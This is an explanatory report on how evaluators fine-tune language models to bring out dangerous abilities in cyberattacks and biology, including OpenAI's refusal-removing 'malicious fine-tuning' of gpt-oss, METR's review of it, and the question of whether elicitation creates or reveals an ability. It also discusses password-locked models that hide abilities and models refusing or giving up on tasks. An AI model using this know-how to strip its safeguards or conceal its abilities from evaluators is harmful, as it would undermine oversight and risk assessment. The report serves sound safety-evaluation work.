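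However, any extra reward can teach the wrong habit. When Normann and colleagues added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the model often tried familiar attacks before seeing any evidence that they would work. Its success rate on the development machines peaked at 90% and fell to 75% by the end of training. With a small bonus for using less computing time instead, the rate fell from 90% to 87%.

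### Sorting failures before the final test

After training, the model will still fail some development tasks, and the evaluator has to decide which failures to work on. ARC Evals, now METR, proposed a way to do this in its 2024 guidelines, aiming to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without making all of that effort. The evaluator gives the model basic training in tool use and agency, along with good tools, and then sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

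A *spurious* failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix for it would work on almost any task. Examples include refusing the task, waiting for a human to confirm a plan, submitting an unchecked answer with most of the budget left, and software bugs. A *real* failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point or losing sight of the goal, has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether training would help. A *tradeoff* is easy to correct on one task, but the correction may hurt performance on others. For instance, training a model not to abandon promising attacks too soon may leave it stuck on hopeless ones.

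| Failure | On development tasks | On the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix it or work around it | Fix it and rerun, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Try to remove it by training or better software | Let the failure stand |
| Tradeoff | Try to remove it, or decide to work around it | Let it stand if the evaluator tried to remove it; otherwise work around it |

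If GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 because its terminal had crashed, the evaluator would repair the terminal and let the model continue. If it stalled because it misunderstood how two machines were connected, the failure would count, as long as the evaluator had tried to train that skill on practice networks. The evaluator can stop work on the development tasks after addressing every major type of failure, or after addressing the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

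These rules give the evaluator a good deal of discretion, and calling a failure "real" keeps the score down. To guard against misuse, ARC Evals requires the evaluator to write an explanation of every failed run, which an outsider can check against the record. Excluding or repeating runs because of spurious failures must not lower the total score. As a rough test, an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to notice and correct spurious failures, and they should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is.

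Evaluators can also check for overfitting and memorisation. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test, especially if it also fails in different ways, the evaluator may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks and should try a less specialised version. The model's success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and occasional successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses.

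An evaluator who suspects memorisation should exclude a task only on specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution. If a surprisingly high score were enough, a developer could discard any success it disliked.

ARC Evals recommends checking the procedure by running it on a familiar model, and suggests also trying it on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure recovers the hidden ability. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR's protocol has a similar standard, which is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. Ideally, another team then tries to improve on the result.

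When ARC Evals wrote the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation in this way, or tested whether the three types of failure are distinct or respond to training as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Later evidence casts some doubt on the categories. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss on security challenges. The trained model still made formatting mistakes and gave up early to guess an answer. ARC Evals would class these failures as spurious and expect a little training to fix them. The advice to work around such failures on the final test still seems sound, since an attacker might find a fix that the evaluator missed.

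### How small gains add up over a long run

A simpler version of the earlier 32-step calculation uses ten independent steps. A model that completes each step 80% of the time completes all ten in about 11% of runs (0.8^10). If training halves its error rate, so that it completes each step 90% of the time, it completes all ten in about 35% of runs, more than three times as often.

Real steps differ in difficulty, so an average success rate can be misleading. Nine steps with 99% success rates and one with 10% also average about 90%, but the model would complete all ten in only about 9% of runs. Perfecting the nine easy steps would increase this to 10%, while raising the hard step's success rate to 50% would increase it to about 46%. The evaluator therefore needs to find the step where the model usually fails and choose practice tasks that train the skill it requires.

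A model can also succeed more often than the independence assumption predicts. If it notices each failed step and gets one more try at the same odds, an 80% step becomes a 96% step, and all ten succeed about 66% of the time. Success on every step may also depend on the same thing, such as understanding the network. A model that understands it in four runs out of five, and then gets everything right, is 80% reliable on each step and on the whole attack. But one error can also make later errors more likely, as Rahman and colleagues found, in which case practice on early steps may help more than the formula suggests. Evaluators should therefore use the formula to see why small gains might matter, and measure the whole operation directly.

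### Measured gains from training

Several groups have measured models on held-out hacking tasks before and after training. Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on their 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories and tested them on 323 challenges from three other collections. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 22.0% to 31.9%. Most of its successes came from high-school-level challenges, where its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. Its score on university-level challenges more than doubled from 4.7%, but was still only 10.4%.

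In a companion study, *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used no practice machines. They had one copy of a language model play a security expert and another, which could see a published solution, imitate the computer's replies. Training on 9,464 of these simulated trajectories brought Qwen3-32B to 33.4%. CTF-Dojo scored only slightly lower with about a twentieth of the data, which suggests that recordings from real machines are more useful for training, although the two studies sampled the models' answers differently.

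| Model | Training | Held-out test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 486 real trajectories | 323 CTFs | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated trajectories | 323 CTFs | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 9,464 simulated trajectories | 323 CTFs | 12.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,000 real trajectories | 12 privilege-escalation scenarios | 40.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, after that training | RL | 12 privilege-escalation scenarios | 79.2% | 93.3% |

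Normann and colleagues report the largest gains. They ran each of the 12 scenarios ten times and allowed 20 rounds of action per run. Both stages of training together cost about $121. Without the training, Qwen3 14B, a model from the same family that is more than three times as large, succeeded in only 51.7% of runs. Claude Opus 4.7, also without the training, succeeded in every run.

The training also made the result depend less on the prompt. The original Qwen3 4B fell from about 42% with a detailed prompt to 22% with a minimal one, while the fully trained version stayed between 88% and 92% across three prompts. An evaluator who fine-tunes is therefore less likely to underestimate a model because of how the prompt was worded.

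Larger models can benefit too. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 1,000 walkthroughs of simulated break-ins more than doubled its success rate on similar tasks, to 72.72%.

Wei and colleagues report the best-known figure, an improvement of more than 40% over the baseline using eight hours of GPU time, but it is easy to misread. They tried five ways of improving a model without outside help, including the self-training on 33 successes. The biggest gain came from having the model rewrite its instructions after each failed attempt, which changes no weights. They also compared success within several attempts to a single-attempt baseline of 58%, so some of the improvement comes from trying again.

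In that experiment, five passes of self-training on the 33 trajectories made the model better than the original on 36 held-out challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, its attempts had become more alike, which lowered its chance of solving a challenge at least once in many tries. An evaluator should therefore decide when to stop training based on how many attempts the threat model allows.

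Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can retry indefinitely on a copied file, but a live network may lock accounts or block the attacker after a few failures. An attacker targeting a live network therefore has to improve the model before the attack. Training on related tasks is one of the few ways to do so, which makes it more relevant to an attack on a company than its modest place in their comparison might suggest.

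### From short challenges to long runs

None of these experiments used an operation as long as The Last Ones to test a model before and after training. Wallace and colleagues came closest when they trained gpt-oss on 264 security challenges and tested it on simulated networks that require a sequence of steps. Without hints, it scored 0% both before and after training. The model could still have made progress, because an attempt that stalls at a later step also scores 0%.

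Normann and colleagues withheld one type of weakness, the Docker escape, from training. The trained model succeeded in all ten runs of every scenario whose type it had practised, even though the machines were new. On the Docker escape, it succeeded in none of ten runs after supervised fine-tuning and in two after RL. In the failed runs it recognised the opening and usually gained control inside the container, but it could not get from there to the machine outside. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the training, succeeded in all ten. The practice apparently taught skills for particular kinds of attack more than a general ability to break into computers. An attack that spans 20 machines would probably require some skills that the evaluator had not thought to include in the training.

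The gap that Irregular reported between single tasks and chained ones appears even in the most capable models. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level CTFs in AISI's first tests, but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that on every attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest single tasks, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours, but it completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

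Further training by the developer may narrow this gap. The later version of Mythos Preview that solved Cooling Tower also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, and AISI does not report what Anthropic changed, so the improvement may not come from practice on short security tasks.

The recordings in these studies would also have given a model little practice at managing a long operation. Zhuo and colleagues stopped each attempt after 40 turns and trained only on trajectories of up to 32,768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its simulated networks, and found that models would probably do better with more. An evaluator preparing a model for The Last Ones should include some practice networks that take hours to complete, alongside the cheaper short challenges. Counting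 the steps completed at each length would show whether the training helps the model keep going or only improves its work on single steps.

### Whether heavily trained models still gain

If the agent training that leading models receive before release has already brought out most of what they can do, an evaluator's extra weeks of work will add little. METR's experiment with GPT-4 fits this view, since METR's work added much less than OpenAI's training had. It also fits the gpt-oss result, where the model's score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's earlier general agent training.

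The forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues the opposite, that companies move on to new models before finding out what existing ones can do. One commenter replied that large-scale RL should by now have brought out most of a model's ability on tasks like those in its training. Ability on tasks with hard-to-check goals might still be under-elicited, but an evaluator could cautiously assume that the model would do as well on these as on the tasks it was trained on. Another commenter was less confident about training than about scaffolds, because reasoning models had shown that earlier models had more to gain from further training than people expected.

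*Cyber-Zero* provides weaker evidence against diminishing returns than it first appears to. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which had already been trained as a software-repair agent, gained 13.6 points from the security trajectories, more than Qwen3-32B did. But much of that gain may have been recovery, because the software training had apparently made the model worse at security challenges. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model it was built from, scored 23.2% on the same challenges without any security training. The smaller version of the software agent scored zero before the security training, although its parent model scored 10.8%, so a spurious problem such as using the wrong command format may explain part of the loss. Still, these results show that agent training in one field does not necessarily prepare a model for another.

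In the CTF-Dojo experiment, more capable models gained at least as much as weaker ones. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 each improved by 5.6 points, and the 32-billion version, which started with the highest score, improved by 9.9. But none of them had received as much agent training as today's leading models. The large gains in the study by Normann and colleagues have the same limitation, since Qwen3 4B is a small model that started with plenty of room to improve.

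The argument for diminishing returns is therefore most convincing for a leading model whose developer has already trained it on many security exercises. It is weaker for a model trained mainly to write software, and for operations that differ in length or kind from the tasks a model was trained on. Under the simple formula, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 96% would raise success on a 32-step attack from 19% to 27%. Most of these experiments were too small to detect a one-point change on component tasks.

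An evaluator can test the argument by training the model on increasing amounts of practice material and tracking its score on the development tasks. If the score stops rising across several kinds of practice, more of the same training is unlikely to help. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, the largest model's score was still rising almost in proportion to the number of trajectories when the data ran out.

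## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss for misuse before its release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight reasoning models. It had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing, according to CFG's think-tank commentary *Can open weight models ever be safe*. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous it had become. They call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Their paper is the most detailed public account of a developer fine-tuning a model for a dangerous capability evaluation.

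According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach the "High" level of the company's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would add much to what attackers could already do with other open-weight models.

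### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure and a compute budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker can collect training data on harmful tasks and do substantial further training, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The compute part of this assumption is weaker than it looks. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is within a seven-figure budget. An attacker who could pay for such a run would still need OpenAI's data and methods, and money for the failed experiments that usually precede a successful run. The assumption therefore depends mostly on the attacker's lack of expertise.

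This threat model excludes richer attackers and some cases in which successive users build on each other's modifications. In an example from METR, which reviewed the work, a biology start-up heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to develop further.

OpenAI's team had some advantages over the attacker it imagined. It used the RL system OpenAI trains its own reasoning models with, and some of its biology datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. The team trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, which was similar in ability to the released model.

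The team first removed the model's refusals with an extra stage of RL that rewarded answers complying with unsafe requests. This brought the refusal rate on such requests close to zero, and after the team slightly adjusted the training settings, the model kept its ability on general benchmarks. Outsiders soon removed the refusals too, by various means, and CFG reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safety guardrails have appeared since the release.

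### Gains in biology

For the biology version, OpenAI continued training gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and let it search the web while it reasoned. The model could already browse, and OpenAI had found with earlier models that browsing substantially improves scores on biology risk tests. The training data included public and internal biology datasets and the browsing tasks used to train OpenAI's Deep Research product.

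gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team trained it on this skill. They used o3, an earlier closed model from OpenAI, to insert errors into protocols from the internet for gpt-oss to find.

The researchers compared the trained model with human experts, a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and three open-weight models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so a lower score than o3's was evidence that gpt-oss was also below that level.

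| Biology test | Human expert score | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20%; model scored higher | Lower | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80%; model scored lower | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
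| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published protocols | 54%; model scored lower | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4%; model scored lower | Lower | Better than all three |

The model improved most on the long written answers. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model did better than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. Removing refusals is not task-specific fine-tuning, and practice with a browser is closer to general training in tool use, so the extra biology data seems to have contributed less. The trained model did not match the experts at finding errors in protocols, even with exercises made for that purpose.

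OpenAI's two documents report different top scorers on the multiple-choice test. Wallace and colleagues put the trained model one point ahead of o3, while the model card gives o3 the highest score. The paper's results come from the near-final version and the card's from the release version, which may explain the difference.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the trained model scored about the same as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. Over this wider set of tests, it found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

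The team also looked for other ways an attacker might improve gpt-oss's results. Taking the most common of several answers did not help. The team found no evidence that an attacker could quickly improve the model by restoring biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it first trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained another model, o4-mini. After the team removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models got similar biology scores. This comparison is indirect, since the models may have differed in other ways and the team did not train gpt-oss on the missing material.

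### Little gain in cybersecurity

The team trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, some at high-school level, some at university level and some without a difficulty rating. They used Cybench, a public collection of challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept a separate professional-level set for the final test. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web. To stop it looking up answers, the team blocked websites that held solutions to the challenges, as well as pages that contained the flag or, in most cases, the challenge's name. The team saw no cheating with the browser.

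According to OpenAI's model card, training raised the model's score on the professional challenges slightly, within the margin of error. The trained model still scored 3 percentage points below o3. The score was the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in 12 attempts.

OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks. In the hardest, the model had to move between several machines belonging to an online shop. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of them. The paper by Wallace and colleagues reports some success with hints, while the model card reports none, and neither document explains the difference.

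OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 on each network, the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate is about 10% per attempt, by the formula given earlier.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, without extra training, on ten practice machines from the website Hack The Box and counted the intermediate steps it completed as well as complete successes. The model took over none of the machines but completed an average of about 42% of the steps. Meta gave it detailed guidance and supplied the result of any step it failed, so these runs were easier than OpenAI's. A similar count on the simulated networks would have shown OpenAI whether its training had helped the model get further.

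### Why the cybersecurity training helped so little

The changes that had helped in biology made little difference in cybersecurity. According to Wallace and colleagues, the original model never refused a request on the cybersecurity tests, so training it not to refuse did not help. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something helpful in only 4%.

The researchers found that most of the remaining failures had little to do with security knowledge. Besides the formatting mistakes and early guesses already described, the model misunderstood time limits, spent too long on slow commands, overlooked hints and abandoned promising approaches. The researchers regard these as failures of general agency, so they were not surprised that security practice did little to improve a model that already had extensive agent training.

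This explanation is plausible, but an attacker might still achieve larger gains. A better scaffold might warn the model about time limits or divide the work among several copies of it, and the researchers cite earlier studies in which dividing the work improved performance. An attacker could also train the model on long computing tasks outside security. OpenAI's experiment is evidence that more practice on similar short challenges would not produce larger gains, but it is much weaker evidence about these other approaches.

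Meta gives some reason to doubt that gpt-oss never refused. On Cybench, it saw several replies where the model described how to solve a challenge but didn't carry out the steps. Meta suggests that these might be "soft refusals", which a check for outright refusals could miss. Soft refusals cannot fully explain why gpt-oss did not overtake o3, however, because OpenAI also tested the version trained not to refuse, and it did not overtake o3 either.

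The small number of practice challenges cannot fully explain the result either. In the study by Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-32B gained ten points from recordings of only 274 challenges, about as many as OpenAI used. However, Qwen3-32B had received less agent training than gpt-oss, and it learned from recordings, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on RL.

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on recordings of successful attempts by a forerunner of o3. In case the style of the recordings made them hard to learn from, it had gpt-oss rewrite them in its own words, but neither version helped. In another experiment, gpt-oss proposed several actions at each step and chose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

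The remaining option was to let the model try more times. To estimate how many attempts it would need, the researchers fitted a curve to its results on the professional challenges:

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the success rate of a single attempt, and *α* accounts for how much repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. Attempts are independent if *α* is 1, but if it is 0.5, 100 attempts are only as likely to produce a success as 10 independent ones. For example, a model with a 20% success rate would need 7 independent attempts for a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, but 39 if *α* were 0.5.

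The fitted curve predicted that gpt-oss would reach 75% after 367 attempts. The researchers call this a naive estimate, and it is probably best treated as a rough order of magnitude. If they fitted the curve to the 16 attempts per challenge described in the model card, the estimate assumes more than 20 times as many attempts as the data covers. Some challenges might also remain unsolved however often the model tried. Making 367 attempts might be feasible on a private copy of open-source software, but hardly on a live system.

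### Whether this was the worst case

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues say they aimed to understand the "ceiling for adversarial misuse", but OpenAI says in its model card that its capture-the-flag scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". The results are better read as an estimate of what the assumed attacker could achieve in August 2025 than as a ceiling.

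The training data may be the weakest part of that estimate. The researchers acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and did not cover all the relevant skills. For example, the security challenges included plenty of cryptography but no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also included no practice networks, although OpenAI used simulated networks to test longer attacks.

Two later studies suggest that attackers could gain from more data. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on harmless-looking chemistry answers from stronger closed models. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open model and an unrestricted closed one. The gains grew with more data and more capable closed models, so an attacker may be able to improve an old open-weight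 model further as closed models advance. In cybersecurity, Li, W and colleagues (2026), a seven-person team, report in *Feyospace-v1* that further training improved three open-weight models by an average of 23.76% on a test of software vulnerabilities and 10.49% on capture-the-flag challenges. Neither study shows how much gpt-oss would have gained, but given their results, OpenAI's small cybersecurity gain is a poor guide to how much training can improve open-weight models in general.

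The choice of RL is easier to defend. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* finds that RL on automatically checked tasks has produced the largest gains in this field. If trained on networks as hard as the five in the test, gpt-oss would have succeeded too rarely to learn, but OpenAI could have started with easier networks, as an attacker might.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but it did not have the capacity to give DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking the same training or tools. Their scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them, and the comparison probably exaggerates the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. Even so, on most of the biology tests at least one of these models scored close to gpt-oss.

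Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight models, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical capability, so the total risk can grow even when the marginal risk of each release is small. In August 2025, they wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the version of their paper accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, they say instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

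The researchers did no malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's framework tracks, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. They thought gpt-oss was far from the High level and that incremental training was unlikely to improve it much, since its original training had already included many software and research tasks. They did test the original model and the version without refusals on software and research benchmarks, and judged both to be below High. The small gain from fine-tuning in cybersecurity gives some support to this reasoning, but the researchers predicted the worst case for self-improvement without training a model to test it.

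### METR's review

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang examined the method as outside reviewers before the release. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini. It also held a one-hour question session with the researchers.

OpenAI gave METR the narrow task of suggesting ways to improve the elicitation or useful tests to add. The suggestions had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before it was published in October 2025. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one comparison between the early draft and the published paper, but METR says its conclusions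 did not change.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA measures performance correctly | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and tested the models again |
| Train on biology tasks more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols with planted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing per question | Published results for several numbers of attempts |
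| State the attacker's assumed compute, expertise and data | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for the version with refusals removed |
| Publish clear criteria for the High level | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

METR was interested in ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A moderate improvement on this test could therefore have affected whether OpenAI rated a model as High. This makes the added training on protocol errors one of the most useful changes from the review.

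By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the six urgent ones. In its model card, OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 12 urgent recommendations from all three reviewers, which METR mistakenly describes as nine of the 17. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received in total.

OpenAI was more willing to change the training than to add tests. METR says OpenAI carried out five of its seven recommendations on elicitation, but only two of its six on additional evaluations. OpenAI also declined an urgent recommendation to have the model make several attempts at every test and choose the best. It had tried something similar in cybersecurity and expected little further gain. That expectation was reasonable, but results from every test would have been better evidence for a claim about the worst case.

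The most serious gap is the missing definition of High. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them in advance. Outsiders can see that the trained model scored below o3 on most tests, and that OpenAI placed o3 below High. Without the thresholds, they cannot tell how far below High the trained model was, or whether a few more points on ProtocolQA would have changed the decision.

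### Later tests and more capable models

No full repeat of OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss appears to have been published. Meta released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight programming model, without including malicious fine-tuning in its assessment, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It acknowledged that a more comprehensive assessment would include such training and said it planned to add it in future. Meta's assumption is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's threat model, since an attacker can hire an expert or start from a version that someone else has already retrained.

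Other researchers have adopted the idea more readily. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies a similar threat model to AI models trained on biological sequences, and assumes attackers will fine-tune them on public data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing open weights. It also calls for developers to test other changes an attacker could make, such as merging the model with another or editing its weights directly.

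OpenAI's scores describe the models of August 2025, when it considered every model it had tested to be well below the High level in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. Astra had written working attacks against a hardened browser and operating system, using previously unknown vulnerabilities.

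Open-weight models have improved as well. In July 2026, the British and American government testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) examined Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. Without fine-tuning by the testers, it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The strongest closed models they had tested completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. An attacker would now probably start from a newer open-weight model, so a low worst-case estimate for gpt-oss is weak evidence of what open-weight models make possible today.

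## Revealing an ability or teaching it

OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss beat human experts on written questions about biological threats, mainly because it had stopped refusing and could browse the web. Few people would doubt that this score reflects the model's own ability. A pass after heavy training on related tasks is harder to interpret. With enough training data, almost any model might pass almost any test, so the pass may show what the model learned from the data rather than what it could already do.

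One participant in a forum discussion of dangerous capability evaluations asked whether enough fine-tuning would undermine any test. They predicted that training a model on a billion tokens of virology papers would greatly raise its score on a virology test, possibly even if its original training had included the same papers. Another participant replied that this was the reason to fine-tune. Someone who stole the weights would train the model for the job they wanted done, so a test of what stolen weights make possible should include such training. The second participant agreed that a test could leave out fine-tuning if the model was available only through an interface that didn't offer it.

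The two participants wanted the score to describe different things. The score a model reaches after training on some data is direct evidence of what an attacker with the same model and similar data could do. To conclude something about the model alone, the evaluator also has to assume that other models would not have done as well with the same data. If they would all have done as well, the score mostly describes the data.

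The objection applies only when a model passes the test. Its premise that enough data will get any model through any test is also doubtful, since practice on security tasks barely changed gpt-oss's score.

### Suppressed, assembled and supplied abilities

Training can raise a score by removing something that suppresses an ability the model already has. Refusals are the usual example, and researchers use password-locked models to imitate this kind of suppression. An unfamiliar answer format can also hide an ability.

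Training can also help a model assemble an ability from parts it already has. A model might be able to scan a network, steal a password and log in to another machine, yet never do all three in the right order. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reproduced this situation with three small models and two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451.

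After learning the operations separately, the models performed each one almost perfectly. But they solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then gave the same RL training to versions of the models that had first seen 0, 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations. The table gives the success rate per attempt before and after RL.

| Worked combinations seen first | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
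|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

Gemma improved without any worked combinations because it had occasionally succeeded on the training problems. Before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. An evaluator who sees no successes on the final test therefore can't assume that RL would have no successes to reinforce during training.

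Qu also trained versions that had never practised the second operation by itself. After training on 300 worked examples of combined problems and RL, they solved 17% to 40% of the combined problems per attempt. Before RL, they already solved a few of these problems but almost always failed when asked for the second operation alone. Testing a component task by itself can therefore miss a skill that the model uses in a longer task.

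The training data can also give the model information it lacks and could not work out, such as the details of an unpublished weakness in a common program. If the model exploits that weakness after training on recordings that reveal it, whoever found the weakness deserves much of the credit.

### Why the line is one of degree

A language model assigns some probability to every possible text, so even a weak model could in principle produce a flawless 32-step attack. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more useful notion called "accessible support", which is the set of behaviours a model can produce within a practical budget. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The boundary depends on the budget and on how the evaluator samples and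 scores the model's attempts. A success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts is within reach of an evaluator with a million runs but not one with 20.

The mathematics of RL has no sharp boundary either. Developers often penalise a model during RL for moving too far from its original behaviour. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of a response *y*, and *R*(*y*) is its reward, the ideal result of this training gives the response a new probability *q*(*y*), where:

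*q*(*y*) is proportional to *p*(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*)

A larger *β* means a stronger penalty. If a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/*β*), which is about 22,000 when *β* is 0.1. An attack that worked once in 10,000 attempts before training would then work 69% of the time, while one that worked once in a million would work 2% of the time. A weaker penalty could make the rarer attack reliable too. Actual training may fall well short of this ideal if successes are too rare to reinforce.

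Researchers disagree about which description fits RL better. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create new abilities by making the individual steps of a solution more reliable. In a ten-step operation like the one described earlier, this could turn almost certain failure into frequent success. Before training, the model could sometimes do each step, but for most practical purposes it could not complete the operation.

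Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tried to separate the two effects. They point out that a rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% could mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the old ones more often. They therefore counted the problems that a search-using model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Some questions required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. The original model solved 77 of 100 such questions. After RL on 200 training problems, it solved 81. When trained instead to imitate expert solutions to the same problems, it solved only 73.

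Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model could do. The evidence is thin, because the trained model solved only five questions that the original had not, and lost one. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the model gained three and lost three, so changes of this size may be partly chance. The original model might also have solved some of the five if given more than 64 attempts. According to their own analysis, RL worked by favouring strategies the model already used, which could just as well count as elicitation.

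### Giving a weaker model the same training

An evaluator can also train a weaker model on the same data to test how much the data contributed. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, comparing 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 outscored older models trained with the same amount of compute by an average of 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

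The researchers suspected that the newer models had had more practice at this kind of task. They gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test. To check their explanation, the researchers trained copies of older models on the practice material. The copies gained a similar lead over the originals, and that lead disappeared once both groups received the full training.

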